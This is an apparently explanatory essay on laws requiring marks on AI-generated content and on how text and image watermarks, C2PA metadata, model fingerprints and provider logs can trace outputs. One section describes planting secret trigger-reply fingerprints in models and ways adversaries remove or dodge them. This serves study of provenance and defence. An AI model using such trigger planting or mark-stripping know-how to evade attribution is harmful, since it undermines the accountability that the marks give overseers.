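The text of SB 1000, which CalMatters (2026) publishes, requires a "latent disclosure", a hidden mark, in images, video and audio that an AI system has created or altered. Providers must include it as far as is technically feasible. It has to convey:

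- the name of the provider
- the name and version of the AI system
- the date and time of creation or alteration
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created the content or altered it

Minor changes such as cropping and resizing do not trigger the duty, and text needs no mark. Where the law applies, it reaches the third level, but it requires disclosure of the AI system, not the underlying model. So a company whose app runs on another company's model could apparently comply by naming only the app.

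Fábrega and colleagues examined the 2024 version and doubted that a watermark could always hold this much information. Capacity varies with the medium, and text watermarks can typically carry only a few bits. California avoids the worst of this problem by excluding text. It also lets the mark link to a permanent website instead of containing the details. A provider that used such links would need to keep a record of every output online indefinitely, although the record would not have to mention the user.

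#### Protection for users, and a gap in it

SB 1000 has the most explicit privacy rules of any of these marking laws. Providers must offer a free "disclosure verification tool" that reads their marks. The tool must display "system provenance data", which the law defines as information about the device, system or service, or about authenticity, that nobody could reasonably associate with a particular user. It may display personal information only if the person expressly consents after a warning that the information can't be removed from copies already in circulation. This exception is new. The earlier version barred the tool from displaying any "personal provenance data", according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

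The provider may not keep personal information about people who use the tool, or from the files they check, beyond what the Act makes strictly necessary. A broader rule bars the provider from requiring personal information for access to its AI system unless it strictly needs that information to comply with the Act. Taken literally, this could stop a company from demanding a phone number at sign-up, because none of the disclosure duties depends on one. It is unclear whether a court would read the rule so broadly.

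The unique identifier is harder to reconcile with these protections. The Act does not specify what it must identify, and the rules on retaining information cover the verification tool, not the provider's record of who generated each output. A provider might give each output a random number and keep no record of the user, or it might use numbers that match entries in its customer database. In the second case, the tool arguably could not display the number, because an identifier that leads to a customer may be personal information. But the file would still contain the number, and the provider could still use it to look up the customer.

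#### Licensees, platforms and cameras

The original Act covered only providers with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 removed the threshold, so the duty now applies to anyone who produces an AI system publicly accessible in California. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

A provider that licenses its system to another company must tell the licensee about its obligations. If the provider learns that an identifiable licensee has altered the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, and to report which it did. If no report arrives, or the licensee admits that it did neither, the provider must inform the state's Attorney General. Providers do not have to monitor or investigate licensees.

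AB 853 extends the duties to websites that offer AI systems for download. From 1 January 2027, these websites may not knowingly make available a system that fails to place the required disclosures (Mayer Brown, 2025). This is the main way California's law applies to open-weight models. The ban covers only systems that the website knows don't comply, and people who download a model can still disable the mark.

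From the same date, large online platforms must detect provenance data, show it to users and leave it in place, according to CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025). The data they show includes any digital signature, which the Act defines as a method of identifying the "user or entity" that vouches for the information. If a photographer signs her pictures, her identity could therefore stay attached to them, but the law does not require her to sign. Manufacturers of cameras, phones and voice recorders have their own duties from 2028.

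### China and India

China regulated this before either did. *Should the United States or the European Union Follow China's Lead* (Henderson, 2023) described China's Deep Synthesis Provisions as one of the first laws to require watermarks in generated content. The provisions also banned deleting, altering or concealing the marks. Labelling measures followed on 1 September 2025. According to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, four agencies issued them jointly, including the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

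China's 2025 measures cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. The translation of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit labels in the file's data. According to Global Times' *China releases notice requiring AI-generated content be properly labelled*, the implicit label contains the content's attributes, the provider's name or code, and a content number. This makes it a second-level mark with an identifier, but as written, the rule requires less disclosure than California's because the label need not name the system or version.

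China differs in the records it requires providers to keep. A user may ask for output without the visible label, but Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* explains that the provider must then make the user's labelling duties clear in the user agreement and keep relevant logs for at least six months. The Chinese text lists information about the recipient among those logs, so the provider must keep a record of who received unlabelled output.

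The older provisions apply more widely. They require providers to keep logs in accordance with the law, as Conventus Law notes, whether or not a user has asked for unlabelled content. Article 9 of the provisions also requires providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile phone number or an identity card, and to refuse publishing services to unverified users.

Together, these rules can make a file traceable to a person. The content number points to the provider's logs, the logs show the account, and the identity check connects the account to a real name. The law already requires the provider to keep the logs and check identities, but the published requirements do not explicitly require the content number to match a log entry, so that link depends on how each provider builds its system.

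India's February 2026 amendment to its rules for online intermediaries requires services that let people create synthetic audio or visual content to label it prominently. Where technically feasible, they must also embed permanent metadata, including a unique identifier, showing which service's "computer resource" made the content. This is roughly the second level. The amendment does not require an account number in the mark or introduce identity checks like China's. However, services must warn users that if they break the rules, the service may identify them and disclose their identity to a victim, subject to applicable law.

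Since 2021, India's intermediary rules have also required large messaging services to be able to identify the first sender of a message when a court or an authorised official orders it. This older duty resembles exceptional access more closely than any marking law does, but it applies whether or not an AI system wrote the message. WhatsApp challenged the requirement in court, arguing that it would break end-to-end encryption.

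### Election laws and proposals to trace users

Fábrega and colleagues collected 43 US and EU bills and laws from 2022 to early January 2025. Only seven had become law. Twenty-nine specified what a disclosure must contain, and 21 of those required a general statement that AI had made the content, which was the most common requirement. Eight required information about the model or tool, and four required details of the content's creation, such as the date and time.

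Two of the enacted state laws, both on election material, are unusual because they put detailed duties on people who use AI rather than on the companies that provide it. Colorado's H 1147 requires metadata that identifies the tool and gives the date and time of creation. The researchers thought most users would lack the skill to add it. Utah's S 131 goes further and requires disclosure of "the initial author and creator" and of later entities that modified the content.

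Of the 43 laws, Utah's is the only one the researchers describe as requiring the author to be named. But it is a poor parallel to key escrow, because the people behind the election material disclose their own identity, much as advertisers do in a "paid for by" line. No AI company has to record its customers or give investigators a way to find them. Whether a state may require political speakers to identify themselves is a constitutional question.

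Researchers have designed multi-bit watermarks, which carry a short message. That message could be an account number, which would make it possible to trace an output to an ordinary user, but none of the laws described here requires providers to do this.

### How many laws reach the user

The table shows what each set of rules requires. "Optional" means a provider may include the information but does not have to. The last two columns also cover records that the provider keeps outside the mark.

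| Rules | AI-made | Provider | Model or system | Account | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes | Optional | Optional | No | No |
| California AI Transparency Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but requires a unique identifier | No |
| China's 2025 measures and Deep Synthesis Provisions | Yes | Yes | No | Through logs | Through identity checks |
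| India's 2026 amendment | Yes | Yes, through the service's computer resource | No | No, but requires a unique identifier | No, but warns users of possible disclosure |
| Colorado H 1147 (election material) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Utah S 131 (election material) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, the author |

None of these laws requires an AI provider to put a user's name or account number in its output. Utah's law can identify a person by name, but only for election material and only through that person's own disclosure. China's rules are the only ones in the table that require providers both to keep logs and to verify users' identities.

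The comparison with escrow is therefore strongest for China, where providers must hold information that can link content to a person, and officials or intruders could misuse that information. It is much weaker for the EU, where the Act requires only a sign of AI origin and, under the Code, providers should delete any logs they keep.

California and India fall between the two because their laws already require an identifying number in each marked file where feasible. If a later rule made providers record which account received each number, the marks would become account-level without any visible change to the files. According to Geist, Canada's Bill C-22 grew out of CALEA in a similar way.

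## How a watermark links text or images to a secret key

Whether a mark can do what these laws require depends on how it gets into the content. In text, the key influences which words the language model selects, and those selections are the only trace a detector can use.

### How a language model chooses a word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, give 50,000 or more tokens as a typical vocabulary. For each new token, the system goes through four steps:

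1. From the prompt and the text so far, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary.
2. The software converts the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
3. It draws one token at random according to those probabilities.
4. It adds that token to the text and starts again.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could easily be "overcast" or "grey" but is very unlikely to be "sugary". If the two likely words fit about equally well, Claude uses a random number to choose between them.

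Normally nobody could reconstruct that random number later. A watermarking system replaces it with one that depends on a secret key. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind watermark that combines the key with the four most recent tokens to compute a "seed". The seed looks random, but the same key and tokens always produce the same seed. Anyone with the key can therefore recompute the seed for any point in the text from the four preceding tokens.

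The number of preceding tokens used to compute each seed is a compromise. As Fernandez (2025) explains in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, using fewer tokens makes the watermark more robust to editing, because each edited word changes fewer seeds. But short sequences recur often, and each repeat produces the same seed, which biases the next word in the same way.

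### Changing the probabilities, or only the randomness

Kirchenbauer's scheme changes the probabilities. At each step the software uses the seed to split the vocabulary at random into a "green list" and a "red list", then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the raw score of every green token before drawing. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a 50% chance, only "overcast" is green, and δ is 2. The chance of "overcast" rises to 88%. When one word is almost sure to come next, as with "Obama" after "Barack", the same addition makes little difference. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also described a simpler version that banned red tokens, which could have made "Obama" impossible there if it were red.

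In 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a method that does not change the model's probabilities. The seed gives each token *v* a number *r* between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the largest value of *r*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the model's probability for that token. An unlikely token has a large exponent, which shrinks its value towards zero, so the software picks it only if its *r* is very close to 1. Fernandez proves that, averaged over random seeds, the software picks each token with probability exactly *p*.

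Anthropic compares this to a board game in which players take their moves from the digits of pi, starting at an arbitrary place, instead of rolling a die. The game plays out as before, but anyone who knows pi can check the list of moves afterwards.

Researchers call the first approach distortion-based and the second distortion-free. The second name is slightly too strong, because the guarantee covers only a single response, as Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) note in *Watermarks Without Verification*. If a provider always uses the same key, repeated answers to the same prompt will be more alike than they otherwise would be.

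### One round of SynthID-Text's tournament

Google uses a distortion-free version of SynthID-Text in its Gemini chatbot. Anthropic uses its own version for Claude, and promises in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* that models launched in the EU since 2 August 2026 will have marking from the first day.

SynthID-Text picks each token through a knockout tournament. Suppose again that "overcast" and "grey" each have a 50% chance. The seed gives every token a score of 0 or 1, and here "overcast" gets 1 and "grey" gets 0. The software draws two candidates using the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score. It draws "overcast" twice 25% of the time, one of each 50% of the time, and "grey" twice 25% of the time. "Overcast" wins in the first two cases, so its chance is now 75%.

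A different key might have given "grey" the higher score, which would cut the chance of "overcast" to 25%. If a key gave both words the same score, the software would break the tie at random and the chance would stay at 50%. Averaged over possible keys, the chance of "overcast" is 50%.

The difference between this and a green list appears when one word is more likely than the other, for example 90% against 10%. If the two words were equally likely, a green list would also treat them evenly on average. The table gives the chance of the more likely word, using a green list that covers half the vocabulary and a δ of 2.

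| Word that the seed favours | How often | Tournament | Green list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The likely word only | 25% | 99% | 98.5% |
| The unlikely word only | 25% | 81% | 55% |
| Both or neither | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Average over keys | | 90% | 83% |

Under the green list, the unlikely word appears 17% of the time instead of 10%, and this distortion gives the approach its name. The tournament avoids the distortion for any probability *p*. A word fills both draws with probability *p*² and exactly one with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Averaged over keys, it wins half of the matches in which it fills only one draw, so its total chance of being chosen is *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*.

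A real tournament has several rounds, each with new scores. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which added 0.57% to the time needed for each token in their test. Later rounds have less effect. If a second round also favoured "overcast", its chance would rise from 75% to 94%, so a third round could add little.

SynthID-Text can also use more than two candidates in each match. This makes the watermark stronger, but it changes the probabilities even on average, so the text loses some quality.

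### Why longer passages are easier to detect

The detector needs the text and the key but not the language model. It recomputes the seed at each position, looks up the score of the token that appears there, and averages the scores. In unmarked text, about half the tokens should have a score of 1, because the key did not influence the choice of tokens.

In marked text, the share of favoured tokens depends on how much choice the model had. With a single tournament round, a choice between two equally likely words produces a favoured token 62.5% of the time, and a choice between a 90% word and a 10% word produces one 54.5% of the time. If only one word is possible, such as "Mathematica" after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the share is 50% and the token carries no evidence of the watermark.

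Suppose that favoured tokens make up 55% of a marked passage instead of 50%. For a passage of *T* tokens, the expected score in standard deviations above chance is

*z* = (0.55*T* − 0.5*T*) / (0.5√*T*) = 0.1√*T*

The top of the fraction is the number of extra favoured tokens, and the bottom is the standard deviation, the usual size of chance variation in the count. The extra tokens increase in proportion to the length of the text, but chance variation increases only with the square root of the length.

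| Length in tokens | Favoured tokens expected by chance | Favoured tokens expected with the mark | Standard deviation | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 110 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| 800 | 400 | 440 | 14.1 | 2.8 |

A detector needs a threshold score of about 2.3 to wrongly flag only 1% of unmarked texts. In this example, it would then catch roughly 18% of marked passages at 200 tokens and 69% at 800. A provider could also reach 69% at 200 tokens by doubling the bias, so that favoured tokens made up 60% of the passage.

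SynthID-Text yields more evidence per token than this because it scores every round of the tournament. *TextSeal* (2026) tests SynthID-Text with the same kind of score, the number of standard deviations above chance.

The calculation assumes that unmarked text matches the key only by coincidence, but repeated phrases can break that assumption. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written biography would gain a point every time the name appeared. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

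With that precaution, a watermark detector has an advantage over software that looks for an AI-like writing style. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) note in *SoK* that style detectors have no theoretical guarantee on false positives, and that researchers can only measure their error rates on limited sets of examples. These detectors may also wrongly flag non-native speakers more often than native speakers. A watermark's false-positive rate depends on the threshold the provider sets, and a plain or formulaic style does not by itself make a text match the secret key.

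The provider normally needs the same key to detect a watermark as to embed it. To check a text from three years ago, it must still have the key it used then. If it deletes old keys, as forward secrecy requires for encryption, it can no longer recognise the text it marked with them. Watermarking therefore requires storing secrets for a long time, as escrow does.

### What happened in tests

Google ran the largest test of SynthID-Text's effect on quality. Dathathri and colleagues compared user feedback on about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Google reported only overall figures, so outsiders can't check them, but the result is what one would expect from a method that preserves the model's probabilities.

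In September 2026 Nemecek and colleagues published an independent test of the public version of SynthID-Text, in its distortion-free form, on two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 500 open-ended prompts three times: once with the watermark, once without it from the same random starting point, and once without it from a different starting point. The two unwatermarked answers showed how much ordinary responses differ from each other. For each of 364 programming problems, the models also wrote ten solutions under each condition.

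| Result | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked prose caught at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose caught at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| Change in perplexity with the watermark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Change in perplexity with a different starting point | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Win rate of marked prose in blind comparisons | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Marked code that passed its tests | 61.8% | 60.7% |
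| Unmarked code that passed its tests | 61.4% | 63.8% |

The detection figures are for a 1% false-positive rate. Perplexity measures how badly another language model predicts the text, so a large rise would suggest stranger writing. A language model also scored the blind comparisons, and most were ties.

The watermark made no more difference to prose than a new random starting point did. For code, it did not measurably lower Gemma's pass rate, but it lowered Llama's by 3.1 percentage points, more than chance would explain. These results suggest that any damage to code is small, although users' most prominent complaint after Anthropic's announcement in August was that watermarking would unavoidably damage it.

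But the detector missed 61% of marked prose at 200 tokens, the EU Code's threshold for marking plain text. Doubling the length helped less than the square-root rule predicts. By that rule, the detector would have missed about 30% at 400 tokens if every passage had the same bias per token. It probably fell short because passages vary, and predictable ones remain hard to detect even when they are long.

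For code, the detector did little better than guessing. Given one marked sample and one unmarked sample, it would score the marked one higher only 55% to 57% of the time. Between 25% and 31% of code samples were identical with and without the watermark. Most were also short, and on Gemma fewer than 1% reached 200 tokens. Nemecek and colleagues say providers must make code as detectable as other outputs. However, the European Commission's guidelines exempt source code from marking, so the failure is less serious in the EU.

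The study tested the published method, not any company's deployment, and Google and Anthropic may use stronger settings or a better detector. The researchers used the simple average score, although Google also distributes a trained detector. All their prompts were in English. They could not test Claude or Gemini directly because no company has released matching outputs with and without the watermark.

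Kirchenbauer and colleagues had reported far better detection in 2023. Using a green list with a δ of 2, they detected 98.4% of watermarked 200-token passages, with a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. On average, about 160 of the 200 tokens were green. Part of the gap comes from the method, because a green list can change word probabilities much more. But they also used OPT-1.3B, a small early model, to continue news-style articles. Dathathri and colleagues say that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, which leaves less room for a watermark to influence the choice. If so, text watermarks will become weaker as models improve, unless providers accept more distortion.

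### How many flags would be wrong

Even at a 1% false-positive rate, the chance that a person's text was flagged wrongly depends on how common watermarked text is. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays of 200 tokens each, and 100 of them carry the watermark. At the rates that Nemecek and colleagues measured, the detector would catch 39 of the 100. It would also flag 1% of the other 900, which is 9 essays. About one in five of the 48 flags would therefore be wrong.

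If only 10 of the 1,000 essays carried the mark, the detector would catch about 4 and wrongly flag about 10, so most flags would be wrong. The university could require a higher score before flagging an essay. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would wrongly flag about one essay in the original example, but by the same bell-curve calculation it would catch only about 15 of the 100 marked ones.

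Watermark detection is more reliable on longer texts. Google's public detector also reports "uncertain" when a text's score falls between two thresholds, which reduces mistakes but leaves more texts without a result.

Even a correct flag can mislead. Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited, and that translations carry the mark because Claude chooses every word. A student who wrote an essay in Spanish and had Claude translate it would therefore hand in a fully marked text. A negative result also proves little, since another company's model, with a different key, could have written the essay.

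A watermark key gives a much less certain result than an escrowed key. An investigator who uses the right escrowed key can see that it has decrypted the message. A watermark key gives only a probability that the watermark is present, and for a few paragraphs of text that probability may be too low to justify accusing anyone.

### Why images can carry more

In SynthID-Text, all the evidence goes toward deciding whether the mark is present. Sending a message as well, such as a model version or an account number, divides that evidence among many bits. Images have far more room for a message. A 512-by-512-pixel image has 262,144 pixels, and software can alter many of them by amounts too small to see. A word is a much larger unit than a pixel, and readers notice a wrong one.

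Most image watermarks from large companies also work differently. After the system generates a picture normally, a neural network called an encoder adds a faint pattern to it. A second network, the decoder, learns to read the pattern even after someone has cropped, resized or compressed the image. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, say Google chose this approach partly so that one detector could recognise images from all its current and future models. By then the company had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026) reports that OpenAI also uses SynthID for images.

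The version of SynthID-Image that Google offers to partners holds a 136-bit message in a 512 × 512 image, or one bit for about every 1,900 pixels. Thirty-three bits are enough to give everyone alive a different number. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) cites Tree-Ring as an image watermark that carries no message and shows only whether a mark is present.

A longer message is harder to preserve. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) examines a design in which the encoder arranges the bits in a grid across the picture, so each additional bit leaves less area for the others. The designer can make the pattern stronger, but then people may see it.

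*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) measured the effect of JPEG compression. At a low strength setting, PixelSeal, a 256-bit watermark, kept 98.8% of its bits, which leaves about three wrong bits in each image. If the errors fell at random, only about one image in twenty would yield the whole message correctly. But when the checker already knew which message to look for, every image passed. Confirming a suspected source is therefore easier than identifying an unknown one. A provider can narrow this gap with an error-correcting code, which uses some of the bits to repair others. ChunkySeal, which carries 1,024 bits, kept only 78.9% of them on a set of small photographs, where guessing would get half right.

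These limits are not fixed. *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) reports a maximum of 656 bits with the same type of network that had previously reached 256.

They also point out that most modern image watermarks have no secret key. The encoder and decoder must be kept secret instead, because someone who obtained the software could learn to write marks as well as read them. Their own design adds a key to both networks. Google protects SynthID-Image partly by keeping its networks private. Gowal and colleagues aimed mainly to make attacks impractical for people who can only use the service from outside, which they considered more achievable than stopping a determined attacker who has the networks.

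## Signed metadata, provider records and model fingerprints

A text watermark typically holds only a few bits, so a provider that wants to state which model made an output, and when, needs another method. Signed metadata has room for both. A provider can also store its outputs and search them later, and outsiders can sometimes recognise a model from its answers or its prose. The comparison with escrow depends mostly on what each method leaves behind for a thief or an official to find.

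### How C2PA signs a file

C2PA takes its name from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that publishes the standard. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, the software that makes a file also builds the record:

1. It writes a series of statements, called assertions, about such things as which tool created the file and what edits followed.
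2. One assertion ties the record to the content. It usually contains a hash, a short number computed from the file, which changes if anyone alters a single pixel.
3. The software collects the assertions into a "claim" and signs the claim with the signer's private key.
4. It stores the assertions, the claim and the signature together as a "manifest", normally inside the file.

Anyone can then recompute the hash and use the signer's public key to check the signature. They also need to know whose key it is, so a certificate authority issues a certificate stating that the key belongs to, say, OpenAI. The checking software has a trust list of certificates it accepts. C2PA (2025) also keeps a trust list for time-stamp authorities, which certify when a signature was made. Certificates expire, so without a reliable date nobody could later tell whether a signature was made while the certificate was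 valid.

A manifest can pass the technical checks even if the checker doesn't recognize the signer. Trust over IP's *C2PA and identity overview* (2024) calls a manifest well-formed if its signature is valid and nobody has changed it since, and trusted only if the signer is also on the checker's list. Even a trusted signature shows only who made a statement, not whether it is true.

This method creates one secret, the provider's signing key. Someone who stole it could issue false records in the provider's name but could not read anyone's conversations. That makes it more like a certification authority's key than an escrow agent's.

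### What the record says about people

C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* says that since version 2.0 the standard has concentrated on "machine" identity, meaning the application, service or device that made or changed a file. OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, includes a sample check of an AI-generated image that lists the issuer (OpenAI OpCo, LLC), the model (gpt-image) and the time of generation to the second. OpenAI states that its marks contain no details about the user, the organisation or the prompt, and the guide tells developers not to infer an account or a person from a result.

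By default, C2PA metadata can identify the model that made an image but not the account that requested it. However, anyone with access to the provider's logs could use the exact timestamp to narrow a search to the images made in that second.

Naming a person requires an extension from a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG). Early versions of C2PA had an author field, but C2PA withdrew it because it did not securely bind the name to the content. Under CAWG's *Identity Assertion*, the person or organisation signs a list of references to other assertions in the file. This signature is separate from the software's, and it is hard for the signer to disown later.

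A news organisation can sign with its own certificate. An individual can use an "identity claims aggregator", a company that checks evidence about her and vouches for the result. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *CAWG identity assertions* lists verified websites, social media accounts, official identity documents and professional accreditations as possible evidence. The aggregator therefore holds a file on each person it has checked, and the AI provider need never see that file. The aggregator must also be honest. The group's *Using the CAWG identity assertion* warns that anyone can create one type of issuer credential, so the group's software trusts only aggregators that the user has explicitly approved.

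The extension is voluntary, and most of its likely users, such as photographers and publishers, want credit for their work. A law could make it compulsory without changing the file format.

### When the record goes missing

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing and changes of file format as ways, besides screenshots, to lose a manifest. The SynthID watermark in OpenAI's images may survive these, so a checker can sometimes still recognise the source.

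A watermark can also restore a missing manifest. In a design that C2PA (2024) presented to the web standards body W3C, the browser detects an invisible watermark in an image and uses it to fetch the manifest from an online store. This makes the record much more durable, but it requires a database that plain C2PA does not. If the stored manifest records only that gpt-image made a picture on a certain date, a thief would gain little from it. If it includes a CAWG identity, any viewer's browser might be able to restore a name that someone stripped from her photograph before posting it. The operator of the store could also log which images people look up. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* treats C2PA as both a label on a file and a new source of data for organisations to store and use.

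### Questioning a model

Signed metadata and watermarks work only if somebody adds them. A model fingerprint is a distinctive behaviour or statistical trait that people can use to recognise a model, even without the operator's help.

Suppose a company sells a medical chatbot without disclosing which model runs it. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, identify the model by asking the chatbot and a set of known models the same questions from the chatbot's field. They also ask the known models to continue the chatbot's answers and to respond to follow-up questions. The best match is the likely source. In the researchers' initial test of four models, each generally assigned higher probability to its own text than to text from the others, and the method relies on this pattern.

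With 27 candidate models and 18 sets of hidden instructions, AdaptPrint identified the right model 80.6% of the time, 32.5 percentage points better than the baseline. The right model was among its top five guesses 92.1% of the time. That is accurate enough to decide which service to investigate, but an error rate of about one in five is too high to prove that a company has broken a licence without other evidence.

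A developer can get stronger evidence by planting a fingerprint before releasing the model. The developer trains the model to answer a secret trigger prompt with a fixed reply that other models are unlikely to give, then later sends the trigger to a suspect service and checks whether the answer begins with that reply. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) describes what such a fingerprint has to survive. Someone who holds the model's parameters can fine-tune it (train it further), compress it, remove parts of it, or screen incoming prompts for possible triggers.

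Each test exposes a fingerprint's trigger to the company under suspicion, so a developer needs many fingerprints. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) planted 24,576 fingerprints in Llama-3.1-8B without making it less useful, about a hundred times as many as earlier methods allowed. The fingerprints persisted after fine-tuning on standard data, but that result does not cover an adversary who fine-tunes specifically to remove them.

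The developer has to keep the list of triggers secret. If it leaks, the operator of a stolen model can block those prompts, but the list contains nothing about users. Both methods also need access to a running model, so they cannot help a newspaper that has only the text of a suspicious letter.

### Naming a model from its prose

When only the text is available, researchers look at style. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adapts one language model into five versions, each trained to predict the writing of a different model (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral or Llama). Its system, ATLAS, runs a new text through all five versions and chooses the one that predicts it best. It compares their predictions word by word and limits how much any single word can count, so that one odd phrase cannot decide the result.

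*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) tests how well the style of eight models, each from a different family, survives rewriting. The researchers trained a simple classifier on vocabulary, grammar, layout and meaning, then had a language model paraphrase the texts.

| Test | Correct | By guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Five families, familiar subjects and versions | 99.7% | 20% |
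| Five families, newer versions | 84.3% | 20% |
| Five families, newer versions and new subjects | 74.3% | 20% |
| Eight families, original text | 81.4% | 12.5% |
| Eight families, fully paraphrased | 71.9% | 12.5% |
| Eight families, paraphrased, without formatting, capitals or punctuation | 55.9% | 12.5% |

The high score at the top of the table is a poor guide to practical use, because a real investigator will meet new models and unfamiliar subjects. When Ko and colleagues retested an earlier classifier, from *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), it also scored 99.6% under familiar conditions, but it fell to 65.3% when both the model versions and the subjects changed. These scores also aren't comparable to a watermark's detection rate, because every text in these tests came from one of the candidate models, so the classifier never had to decide that another model or a person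 had written it.

In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could identify the source of a text without a list of candidates. They generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 companies, then asked other AI models who had written each one. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, named the right company for 60% of the texts and the exact model for 11%. It named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but only 35% of those from the other eight companies. For models released in 2026, it named the exact version only once in 1,792 attempts, usually naming an older model from the same company instead.

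Many of its errors followed a pattern, with the three best detectors attributing at least 89% of the texts from Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Anthropic has accused both companies of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, and a model trained that way can pick up the other's style. Ko and colleagues made use of this with ATLAS, which correctly identified the teacher of every distilled model they tried. But inherited style is a serious problem for attribution, because an investigator who relied on style would take a Kimi text to Anthropic, which would have no record of it.

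Fine-tuning causes a similar problem. Modarres and colleagues found that they could tell lightly fine-tuned versions of the same base model apart. Some of the fingerprint therefore survives, but it also changes, which makes a reference sample from the original model less reliable for identifying its descendants. As *SetPrint* (2026) points out, people routinely fine-tune, compress and redistribute models, so there will be many descendants that nobody has sampled.

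### Why a model is not a user

A fingerprint, like a mark that names the model, cannot distinguish one customer from another. Planted triggers can go slightly further, because a developer could put different triggers in each business customer's copy of the model and find out which customer had leaked it. They still would not identify the person who typed a prompt.

However, people also have their own styles, which the same AI models can recognise. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews written for a 2020 machine learning conference. The organisers had never published the reviews or the reviewers' names, yet the model named the right person for 55% of the reviews. It did best with people who had written a lot online. It identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments overall, and 69% of those from very active users.

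This is a greater threat to anonymous writers than any current watermark, and it involves no key, database or mandate. It is much weaker for AI-written text, because the chatbot's wording replaces the user's. The researchers found that accuracy dropped sharply on text that a detector classed as AI-generated. Having an AI paraphrase one's own writing gave only partial protection, though, because the ideas and subject matter remained. For text written entirely by a chatbot, the provider's account records are still the most direct way to identify the user.

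### Searching the provider's records

A hosted provider runs the model on its own computers, so it handles each prompt and output. It can store them and record which account each came from. If an investigator has a text to trace, the provider can search these records for a match.

If a text is an exact copy of the chatbot's output, the provider can match it to a stored hash without keeping the output itself. But changing even a comma changes the hash. To find edited copies, the provider has to store something that changes less, such as a numerical summary of the meaning, and accept some false matches. A search for a common answer, such as a pancake recipe, may also return records for thousands of people who received nearly the same text.

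Storing only hashes prevents a thief from browsing users' conversations, since nobody can read a conversation from its hash. But someone who already has the text can still use the records to find out who generated it, because attribution is meant to make that possible.

Many providers keep far more than hashes. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI routinely retains tens of billions of conversation logs. Investigators have already used such logs to trace an output to an account. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes the first known federal search warrant to OpenAI for user data. An undercover Homeland Security Investigations agent was chatting with the administrator of several child abuse sites, who mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and its replies. The warrant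 covered the name, address, payment data and other conversations of the user whose account had entered one specific prompt and received two specific, lengthy responses. OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public.

Pfefferkorn considered this warrant properly narrow, because the texts were distinctive and the agent had good evidence against the person who had shared them. She worried about a future "reverse prompt warrant" that could demand every account that had asked about a given subject, as police have asked Google for everyone who searched for a particular street address. Pfefferkorn (2026) reasoned in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that a company able to find one account from its outputs can probably list several. OpenAI's policy is to refuse requests that do not unambiguously identify an account, but the company has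 not said how extensive its search abilities are.

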